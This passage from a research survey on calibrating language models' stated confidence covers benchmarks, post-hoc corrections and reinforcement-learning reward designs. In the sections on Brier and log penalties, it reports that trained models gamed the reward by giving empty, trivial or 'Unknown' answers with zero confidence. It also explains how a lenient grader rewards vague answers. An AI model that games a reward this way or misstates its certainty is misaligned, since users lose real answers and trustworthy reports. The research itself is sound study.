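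Post-training may also raise the confidence a model states. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites work by Leng and colleagues finding that reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, often favour confident responses whether or not they are right.

### Early results and their disagreements

In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned a language model to state probabilities that matched its accuracy well. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that prompting alone could be enough. In models trained with human feedback, the probabilities stated in words were better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. Xiong and colleagues reported the same year that stated confidence was usually too high, perhaps because models imitate the way people express certainty. In their tests,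 agreement among sampled answers was a better measure of confidence.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure token probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they read its token probabilities. They made 20 comparisons, using five open models and four sets of questions. After the bare question, the average token probability was 0.149 and its AUROC was 0.568, well below the 0.702 of stated confidence. After the prompt that had actually produced the answer, the average rose to 0.732 and the AUROC to 0.757. Changing the preceding text also changed which method had the lower ECE in eight of the 20 comparisons, so a claim that stated confidence beats token probabilities means little unless researchers report the full prompt.

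Measured calibration also depends on which answers the model is asked to judge. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked six post-trained models for their confidence in each of the four options of MMLU questions, including the three wrong ones. The stated percentages had ECEs between 0.41 and 0.71, and P(True) did better for all six models. A model that gives a high number for every option does badly on this test, even if its confidence in the answers it chooses is reasonable.

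For some newer models, stated confidence now works better than agreement among sampled answers. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) found that stated confidence had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than agreement among ten samples for Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 397B. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ECE was 0.025 for stated confidence and 0.090 for agreement. Agreement still did better only for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

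### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, has 200 private multiple-choice questions, which its first author wrote by hand to keep them out of training data. There are 50 in each of four categories:

- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
- Calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer.
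- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book.
- Unknowable questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

Fifteen models answered every question three times. If a model refused or its response was unreadable, the researchers recorded a random answer with a confidence of 25%, because excluding these cases would have favoured models that refuse difficult questions. Most refusals concerned word lookup, where models often declined to reproduce copyrighted text.

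The table gives results for eight of the models and for a volunteer who answered the same questions.

| Respondent | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
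| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse than that. This baseline is hard to beat because a guesser who correctly states a 25% chance of being right has little irreducible error. Claude Opus 4.1 failed to beat it, but a model with the same accuracy that stated 67% every time would have scored worse, at 0.220, so Opus 4.1's stated probabilities carried some information. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have improved from 0.367 to 0.247 by stating its overall accuracy every time. Most of its stated probabilities were near 25% or above 80%, and they had little relation to whether it was right.

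The human comparison rests on one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer had the lowest ECE, and their Brier score differed from those of the two leading models by 0.002, which is less than those models' scores varied between runs. The comparison therefore cannot show whether models are better or worse calibrated than people.

The best models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. They stated about 25%, as the prompt suggests for a guess, but were right considerably more often, presumably because the correct options were a little more plausible than the invented ones. Larger models usually had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation. Newer models were not always better, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, among the most recent, came last.

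### Too sure on hard tasks, too cautious on easy ones

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues gave 11 models six sets of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (May 2026), a preregistered study of how stated confidence responds to difficulty. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but they were sometimes underconfident. On logic puzzles from a law school admission test, GPT-4o stated 86% confidence and was right 36% of the time. On reading comprehension, OpenAI's o3 stated 76% confidence and was right 98% of the time.

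Psychologists have long known this hard-easy effect in people. It arises whenever confidence responds less than accuracy to a change in difficulty. Comparing different tests is weak evidence for it, though, because they also differ in subject and format. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model reads a person's sex and the age they have already reached, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the exact probability for any guess:

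P = Σ P(survives to age i) × P(dies at age i, having reached it),

where the sum runs over the ages within the allowed distance of the guess.

For guesses that had to be within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, their average stated confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence hardly changed with difficulty, so its overconfidence rose almost one for one as the best achievable probability fell. The five reasoning models adjusted much better, with an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models.

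Good results on LifeEval don't show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. The uncertainty about when a stranger will die is almost entirely aleatoric, and a model that remembers the life tables can calculate it. About 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly used specific table values, according to an automated check. The hard-easy pattern remained after Michael and colleagues removed every response with any sign of using the tables. But Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose ECE on LifeEval was 0.04, had an ECE of 0.39 on the logic puzzles, where the uncertainty was about its own reasoning.

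### Changing the instructions, the answer or the scale

Rewording the instructions makes little difference to the confidence a model states. Xia and colleagues tried ten versions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". When the answer kept its meaning, stated confidence had a standard deviation of only 0.01 to 0.02 across the versions on two sets of factual questions. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two ways of asking GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 over 100 questions, though one wording could still have produced higher numbers throughout. Neither experiment reworded the questions themselves.

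Stated confidence also barely changed when the answer's meaning changed, which makes this stability less reassuring. In Xia and colleagues' tests, answers with different meanings differed in stated confidence by only 0.03 to 0.07 more than answers with the same meaning. When Kim and Kang gave models answers to rate, the models rated the correct answer only 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong one, and rated the two the same in 46% of pairs. On trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of the correct answer with the form in the answer key raised confidence by 0.114, about twice the difference between correct and wrong answers.

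A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The stated percentage was on average 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, although the difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B. Presenting a model's answer as the user's is therefore a way to reduce overconfidence without training.

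The scale on which a model reports its confidence also matters. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked models for confidence on several scales and measured how well the numbers separated right from wrong answers, relative to what each model's accuracy would allow. All seven models did slightly better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual one from 0 to 100. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models kept giving numbers near the top instead of using the whole range, and the numbers separated right from wrong answers less well.

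### Correcting the stated numbers

Post-hoc calibration also works on stated confidence. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, fitted corrections for 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 200 marked questions each from TruthfulQA and from ARC, a set of school science questions. The table gives some of the models' ECE before and after correction, and the AUROC of their original stated confidence.

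| Model and test | Accuracy | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.477 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.519 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.629 |

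Temperature scaling fails for the weakest models because it cannot lower a stated confidence from above 0.5 to below it. A confidence c above 0.5 has a positive logit, ln(c/(1 − c)), which stays positive when divided by any temperature. If a model always states more than 0.5 but is right only 22.4% of the time, its ECE cannot fall below 0.5 − 0.224 = 0.276, and Shen measured 0.283. Platt scaling can lower the confidence below 0.5 because it also shifts the logit.

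Platt scaling with a positive slope cannot improve AUROC, because it keeps the answers in the same order. The AUROC column shows that several of these models were close to 0.5, the value for random ranking. For those models, Platt scaling does little more than replace every confidence score with the model's average accuracy, which is of little use for choosing which answers to check.

A correction does not transfer reliably between tasks. The best temperature for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Shen also chose confidence thresholds on ARC that kept the error rate among accepted answers at or below 20%, and applied them to TruthfulQA. There, the error rate exceeded 20% for all five models, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

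### Why round numbers limit any correction

In Dai and Wang's tests, each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its responses on a confidence scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 stated 95 42% of the time and was right in 85% of those cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 68% of the time and was right in 79% of those cases. Michael and colleagues found similar rounding on LifeEval, where 91% of the chat models' numbers and 61% of the reasoning models' were multiples of five.

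Out of 1,000 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 684 would have a stated confidence of 100, and about 144 of those would be wrong. A correction based only on stated confidence must change all 684 to the same value, ideally 0.79, the fraction that are correct. Using 0.79 calibrates these answers, but their average Brier score cannot fall below 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.166. A threshold on stated confidence must also accept all 684 answers or none of them.

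Some corrections cause even more answers to share the same confidence level. In Shen's experiments, isotonic regression merged an average of 20 distinct levels into about five, while Platt scaling kept them all. Separating answers that share a level requires further information, such as the kind of question or the agreement among several samples.

### Figures for newer models

Most of the models in these studies have been superseded. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers rarely publish calibration results, so the figures for later models come mainly from benchmarks built for other purposes. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) asks models to prove results in theoretical computer science and to state their confidence in each proof. An automated verifier accepted 15.6% of the proofs by GPT-5.6 Sol at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, and the calibration error was 4.3 percentage points. At the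 "max" setting, the verifier accepted 18.1%, but the error rose to 10.8 points. The calculation squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so these errors aren't directly comparable with ECE. Claude Opus 4.8 had errors of only 1.7 to 2.5 points, but the verifier accepted about 2% of its proofs, and a model with so few accepted proofs can achieve a low error by giving every proof a confidence near zero.

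Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarthRecord*, tested models released in the second half of 2026 on questions about land-use change that required analysing satellite data. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.76 for GPT-6 Sol, 0.79 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.85 for GPT-6.1 Terra, much higher than for Shen's small models, though on a very different task. Opus 5.5 stated a confidence of 0.9 or more in only 1.9% of its runs and was right in all of those. It was right in 89% of its runs on the answerable questions, so a user who accepted only answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 would have discarded nearly all of its correct answers. A post-hoc correction could help here, because the stated confidences already rank the answers fairly well.

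## Can a language model be trained to state calibrated confidence?

A post-hoc correction cannot distinguish between answers with the same stated confidence, so researchers have also tried to train models to state better confidence estimates. Supervised fine-tuning requires a target confidence for each example, but nobody can observe the true probability that an answer is right. Reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule in the reward requires only a label for whether each answer was right.

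### Why guessing is free

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing the year of an obscure battle. A guess earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. The reward is also the same whether the model states a confidence of 10% or 100%. Mehul Damani, a doctoral student at MIT, says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* (2026) that "the model naturally learns to guess when it is unsure."

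### Adding a Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty on the stated confidence. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what might be wrong, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one costs q². If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

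p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term disappears only when q = p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose one candidate answer has a 0.6 chance of being right and another has 0.3. If the model states these probabilities as its confidence, the expected rewards are 0.36 and 0.09. Claiming 0.9 for the better answer would reduce its expected reward to 0.27. A guess with a 10% chance of being right still has a slightly higher expected reward than giving up, but only if the model states a confidence close to 10%.

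Training needs a reward for correct answers as well as the Brier penalty. With the penalty alone, a model that states its true probability p of being correct has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which resulted in a perfect ECE and Brier score but zero accuracy.

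### Why a log penalty can reward wrong answers

Log loss is a proper scoring rule too, so one might expect it to work equally well in place of the Brier penalty. With honest reporting, the expected reward would be

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Its slope is 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative until p reaches 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27.

| Chance of being right | Right answers only | With Brier penalty | With log penalty |
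|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the log penalty, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence receives more reward than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this, which is that a right answer must receive at least as much reward as a wrong one at every stated confidence q. With the Brier penalty, the difference is 2q, which is never negative. With the log penalty, the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero, so no fixed bonus for being right is large enough.

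One test of this was a guessing game in which a hidden set of probabilities determines which of five options comes next. The model saw up to five earlier draws and could decline by answering −1. With the log penalty, it declined nearly every time and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 0.02. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the log penalty did not cause this collapse, and accuracy was 2.6 percentage points lower than with the Brier penalty.

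Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, did find the problem on ordinary questions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA questions after removing two passages at random, which made some questions much harder. The table gives the accuracy.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
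| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the Brier penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty changes the expected reward for honestly reporting a confidence of p to 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. The model therefore gave up most often on hard questions, sometimes answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. Both faulty rewards reduced accuracy almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems, but lowered it by only about one percentage point or less on HotpotQA when all the passages were included. Cutting the weight of the log penalty to about 0.19 prevented the collapse, because the model then has an incentive to fail only when its answer has less than about a 1% chance of being right.

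Tan and colleagues also show that rewards that satisfy the condition can still push a model's errors in different directions. One of their rewards gives q, the stated confidence, for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Stating the true chance of being right still maximizes expected reward, but if that chance is 0.5, stating 0.9 lowers expected reward by 0.40, while stating 0.1 lowers it by only 0.11. With RLCR's reward, either error lowers it by 0.16. Models trained with rewards that penalize overconfidence more were generally less overconfident, so a developer can choose whether to risk overconfidence or underconfidence.

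### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. A third of the HotpotQA questions were missing one of the two passages needed to answer them, and another third were missing both. For comparison, they trained models with the ordinary reward and then fine-tuned a second 7-billion-parameter network to predict whether each answer from these models was right. The table gives accuracy and ECE on the training task and on other tasks, including trivia, science and common-sense questions.

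| Training | HotpotQA | Other tasks | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7%, 0.53 | 53.3%, 0.40 | 56.1%, 0.39 | 47.8%, 0.45 |
| Right answers only | 63.0%, 0.37 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 52.5%, 0.49 |
| Same, with separate classifier | 63.0%, 0.07 | 53.9%, 0.24 | 72.9%, 0.10 | 52.5%, 0.33 |
| RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03 | 56.2%, 0.21 | 72.7%, 0.10 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

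RLCR greatly reduced the ECE with little loss of accuracy. The separate classifier did nearly as well on the training tasks but worse on unfamiliar ones, and it requires running a second large network. But the classifier had a higher AUROC on mathematics (0.78, against 0.67 for RLCR).

Ordinary reward training made calibration worse than in the base model only on unfamiliar tasks, though MIT EECS reports this result without that limit. On the training tasks, the ECE fell along with the error rate, as it did in Yaldiz and colleagues' GRPO experiments.

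Most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. Without that analysis, the HotpotQA model's expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.09. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) report larger drops in accuracy for models trained with both rewards and tested on tasks similar to the training data.

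| Model and task | Right answers only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics (Lee and Lee) | 56.9%, 0.40 | 54.8%, 0.22 |
| Llama 8B, mathematics (Lee and Lee) | 59.5%, 0.35 | 52.1%, 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics (Fan and colleagues) | 70.6%, 0.20 | 68.2%, 0.16 |
| Qwen3 8B, programming (Fan and colleagues) | 58.1%, 0.18 | 55.3%, 0.08 |

This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns the best possible behaviour and not how quickly training finds it. One possible reason for the loss is that RLCR gives little reward for small improvements on problems the model usually fails. By the formula, raising the chance of solving a problem from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.10 to the ordinary reward but only 0.03 to RLCR's.

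Lee and Lee recover most of the lost accuracy by having the model also state its confidence in its reasoning. Their reward penalises a gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. On the first model in the table, this gave an accuracy of 56.5% and an ECE of 0.18. But the extra penalty biases the stated confidences downwards. If its two parts had the same weight as the Brier penalty, the best confidence to state for an answer with a 0.5 chance of being right would be 0.4. Like label smoothing, the penalty may help partly because this bias offsets overconfidence.

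### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

*Rewarding Doubt* avoids any conflict between accuracy and calibration by training only the stated confidence. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, first have the model answer a question and then hold that answer fixed while the model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Dividing by 10 gives q. The reward is

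ln q for a right answer, and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.

The training method moves confidences of 0 and 1 slightly inwards to avoid infinite penalties, and rescales the reward to lie between −1 and 1. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of −3. The log penalty is safe here because the model cannot increase its reward by changing its answer, so the reward needs no bonus for correct answers.

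Training Llama 3 8B on questions from TriviaQA lowered its ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. A probe trained on the model's internal activations had a similar ECE (0.019) but a lower AUROC (0.817).

The probe did not transfer as well as *Rewarding Doubt*. On medical exam questions, which neither method had trained on, the ECE was 0.115 for *Rewarding Doubt*, 0.210 for the probe and 0.448 for the original model. On common-sense questions, *Rewarding Doubt* did not lower the original model's ECE of about 0.28, but it raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.64.

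Damani and colleagues tried a similar approach with the Brier penalty. They took a model they had already trained for accuracy and trained only its analysis and confidence. On HotpotQA, the resulting model's ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. Training accuracy and confidence together may therefore help, though this was a single comparison.

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning is unnecessary when a model chooses from a fixed list and the right choice is known, because directly minimising a scoring rule reaches the same optimum without sampling noise. This direct method does not work for a confidence written as text, because the model samples the digits and the training program cannot calculate how a small change in the weights would change the number.

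Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, computes confidence from token probabilities instead of having the model write a number. It reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and uses the high-confidence token's share of their combined probability as the confidence. Training can then reduce the squared error directly. On mathematics problems, RLCR's stated confidences clustered on so few values that they offered 15 usable thresholds, compared with 372 for CREDO. For models trained on programming and tested on mathematics, the ECE was 0.117 for CREDO and 0.170 for RLCR.

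### Confidence before the reasoning is finished

A model that could detect early that its reasoning was failing could stop and save computation. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) train for this with RLCM (reinforcement learning with confidence margin). They cut the reasoning off at several points, have the model answer several times from each point, and record the share of correct answers. They then train a probe to predict that share.

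The language model's reward is 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus a small multiple of

average confidence at promising points − average confidence at unpromising points.

A point is promising if at least half of the answers generated from it are right. If the probe gives 0.8 and 0.7 at two promising points and 0.4 and 0.2 at two unpromising ones, the margin is the difference between the two averages, 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45. Adding the same amount to all four confidences would leave the margin unchanged, so this term rewards discrimination. Any calibration has to come from the probe, which is trained on log loss.

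Wang and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, RLCM had an ECE of 0.091, compared with 0.130 for ordinary reward training with a probe and 0.189 for RLCR. All three had an accuracy of 61% to 62%. But the original model with a probe already had an ECE of 0.101, so RLCM mostly preserved calibration while accuracy rose from 54%. RLCR was especially badly calibrated on graduate-level science questions, with an ECE of 0.517.

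### Matching words to the model's own uncertainty

All the methods so far are meant to make confidence match accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) instead pursues faithful calibration, in which the confidence a model expresses matches how consistently it gives the answer. Suppose a model gives the same wrong capital in nine of ten attempts. A faithful model would express 90% confidence in that answer, while a model calibrated for accuracy would express much less if its answers to such questions were usually wrong.

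Their method, RLMF, has the model state a confidence for each sentence and compares it with the sentence's consistency across other sampled responses. Let F be the share of sentences for which the two are close. The model also predicts F, and the accuracy of its prediction F′ is

Z = 1 − (F′ − F)².

When a response is more faithful than its group's average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by 1 + Z. If F is 0.8, a prediction of 0.8 doubles the signal, while a prediction of 0.3 multiplies it by 1.75. The reward also includes smaller terms for correctness, calibration to accuracy, and format. Another language model then rewrites the response, replacing the numbers with phrases that suit the reader and the context.

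Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 questions about obscure facts and tested them on ten datasets, using a faithfulness score on which 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen. Reinforcement learning without the factor 1 + Z reached only 0.77 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen. Rewriting the numerical confidence as words lost little faithfulness, with scores of 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. GPT-5 scored 0.61, even with a prompt designed to make it more faithful.

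Faithfulness, the match between a model's stated confidence and the consistency of its answers, can conflict with calibration to accuracy because consistent answers can be wrong. For Llama, RLMF had a higher faithfulness score than plain reinforcement learning but a worse Brier score (0.26 against 0.20). A user who wants to know whether an answer is true needs confidence that matches accuracy.

### The answer key and the next task

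Training a model's stated confidence to match its accuracy requires a way to grade each answer, and the model learns the probability that the grader will accept the answer. If the grader rejects one in ten right answers at random, the model scores best by stating 0.9 confidence in an answer that is certainly right. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers because errors by the automatic checker could make training unstable. Bani-Harouni and colleagues accepted a trivia answer if it shared enough words with the official one. Neither method would work for an essay or medical advice. Training on long texts requires judging their claims separately.

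A lenient marker could also encourage vague answers. Suppose a model has a 0.4 chance of naming the exact year of a battle and a 0.95 chance of naming the right century. If the marker accepts both, RLCR's expected reward rises from 0.16 to 0.90 when the model names only the century instead of the year. The ordinary reward also favours the vaguer answer. Neither reward measures how useful an answer is, so the marker has to enforce the required precision. Damani and colleagues required an exact match on HotpotQA, which rules out such vague answers.

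Even with reliable marking, the training only partly carries over to other tasks. RLCR's ECE of 0.21 on tasks outside HotpotQA is an improvement but still high. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same unfamiliar question and found that the confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1. They suggest training on more varied data. None of these experiments trained a model with more than 9 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the methods would work on the much larger models most people use.

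## How can confidence be given for each claim in a long text?

A biography may contain 20 claims, and a single confidence for the whole text doesn't show which to check. It is also easy to misread. If each claim has a 0.95 probability of being true and the claims are independent, the probability that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. A reader who saw a confidence of 0.36 might reject a text in which, on average, 19 of the 20 claims are true.

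Claims in one text are rarely independent. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the model has confused two people with the same name, which makes every claim false. Each of the 20 claims still has an overall probability of 0.95 if it is true about 99% of the time when there is no mix-up. If the claims are otherwise independent, the chance that the whole text is true is 0.78. Other patterns of dependence could give anything from 0, if every text has exactly one false claim, to 0.95, if the claims are always all true or all false. The expected number of false claims is one in each case, but the probability that the whole text is true cannot be determined from the claims' confidences alone.

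Acting on one confidence judgement for a whole answer can also lower performance. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, tested models that decline an entire question when they are likely to be wrong. On five sets of questions requiring long factual answers, this cut Qwen3-8B's average score, which combines accuracy with coverage, from 65.6 to 30.2.

### From a text to a list of claims

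To measure calibration over claims, researchers split each text into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, label it true or false, assign it a confidence, and compare confidence with accuracy over all the claims. An error at any step changes the result.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence with two claims: that Paris is the French capital and that it dates from the 3rd century BC. How finely a text is split determines how much each part counts. If a model gives each of ten claims a confidence of 0.9 and seven are true, the ECE is 0.2. If the splitting program also extracts ten trivial claims, such as "Paris is a place", and the model is rightly certain of them, the ECE falls to 0.1, although the model is no better calibrated on the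 claims a reader might doubt.

A claim that depends on its context may be impossible to check on its own. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked to continue the series hydrogen, lithium, boron. The model listed the claim "The series starts with the first three elements in the periodic table" with a confidence of 0.99, but nobody can verify that claim without knowing which series it refers to.

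Researchers usually leave the labelling to a judge, a language model that reads a reference text or search results and decides whether they support the claim. If a is the true accuracy of a group of claims, and the judge rejects a share m of the true claims and accepts a share f of the false ones, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f.

Suppose a model is calibrated at a confidence of 0.9. If a judge rejects all the false claims but also one in ten true ones, the measured accuracy is 0.81, so the model looks overconfident. A lenient judge can hide overconfidence. If only 80% of the claims at 0.9 are true, and the judge accepts all the true claims and half of the false ones, the measured accuracy is 0.9.

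Checks of judges against people are often too small or too coarse to rule out systematic errors. *LOVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found a rank correlation of 0.88 between GPT-4o's scores and the average scores of two human annotators on 312 sentences. But a judge whose scores were all 20% too low would still have a perfect rank correlation, and it would distort every calibration figure. Rubashevskii and colleagues checked GPT-4o on 40 claims. Most of its mistakes were labelling true claims false, which makes a calibrated model look overconfident.

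Confidence in a claim can come from the token probabilities of the words that express it, the share of other sampled texts that support it, or a number the model generates as text. These signals are often weak. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared how well six scores based on token probabilities picked out false claims. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the best of the six reached 0.36 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.19 for a random ranking.

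Claims from the same text tend to be right or wrong together, and the final comparison should account for this. Suppose researchers test 183 biographies with 20 claims each, and the correctness of two claims in the same biography has a correlation of 0.1. The 3,660 claims then carry about as much information as 1,260 independent ones. A bootstrap should therefore resample whole texts instead of single claims.

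### A number after every sentence

LoVeC, a method from Zhang and colleagues, scores whole sentences, so the text doesn't have to be split into claims. It trains a model to write a whole number from 0 to 10 after each sentence, and that number divided by 10 is the confidence. The judge also scores each sentence from 0 to 10, so a confidence of 0.5 can mean that half the sentence is right or that the sentence has an even chance of being entirely right.

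One version uses GRPO with a reward based on log loss. Another uses DPO on pairs of texts with identical sentences, where the preferred text has the judge's scores and the other has random wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on WildHallucinations, a set of 7,919 topics from real chatbot conversations, and held out a tenth of the topics for testing. They also tested the model on biographies and on PopQA, which covers people, cities, films and companies. The table gives a version of ECE for graded labels, followed by the rank correlation between confidence and factuality, which measures discrimination. All methods scored the same fixed texts.

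| Method | WildHallucinations | Biographies | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, prompted | 0.060, 0.09 | 0.241, 0.01 | 0.237, 0.05 |
| LUQ (agreement among samples) | 0.215, 0.57 | 0.295, 0.64 | 0.232, 0.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.152, 0.51 | 0.258, 0.56 | 0.259, 0.53 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.025, 0.57 | 0.042, 0.65 | 0.062, 0.63 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.050, 0.60 | 0.073, 0.66 | 0.017, 0.63 |

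The texts were fixed, so greater factual accuracy cannot explain these gains. When the trained models wrote their own texts, length and accuracy barely changed. The original model and the DPO model both averaged 134 words, with average factuality scores of 0.72 and 0.74 respectively.

LoVeC ranks sentences only slightly better than LUQ does. Its ECE is much lower, but LUQ had no training on the judge's labels, so the gap might shrink if researchers corrected LUQ's scores on held-out data. LoVeC has a clearer advantage in speed, running about 20 times faster because it needs no extra samples.

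The judge's quality affected training, but not consistently. When Llama 3 8B replaced GPT-4o as the judge that labelled the DPO pairs, the error on WildHallucinations rose from 0.050 to 0.098. But the GRPO version, which used the Llama judge throughout, had the lowest error on that dataset.

LoVeC can still give high confidence to a false sentence. In a published example about *Daubert*, a US Supreme Court case on scientific evidence, the model gave 8 out of 10 to the false statement that the case moved the evaluation of expert evidence to a panel of scientific advisers. It gave 10 to a later, correct statement that the trial judge has this role.

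### A list of claims before the answer

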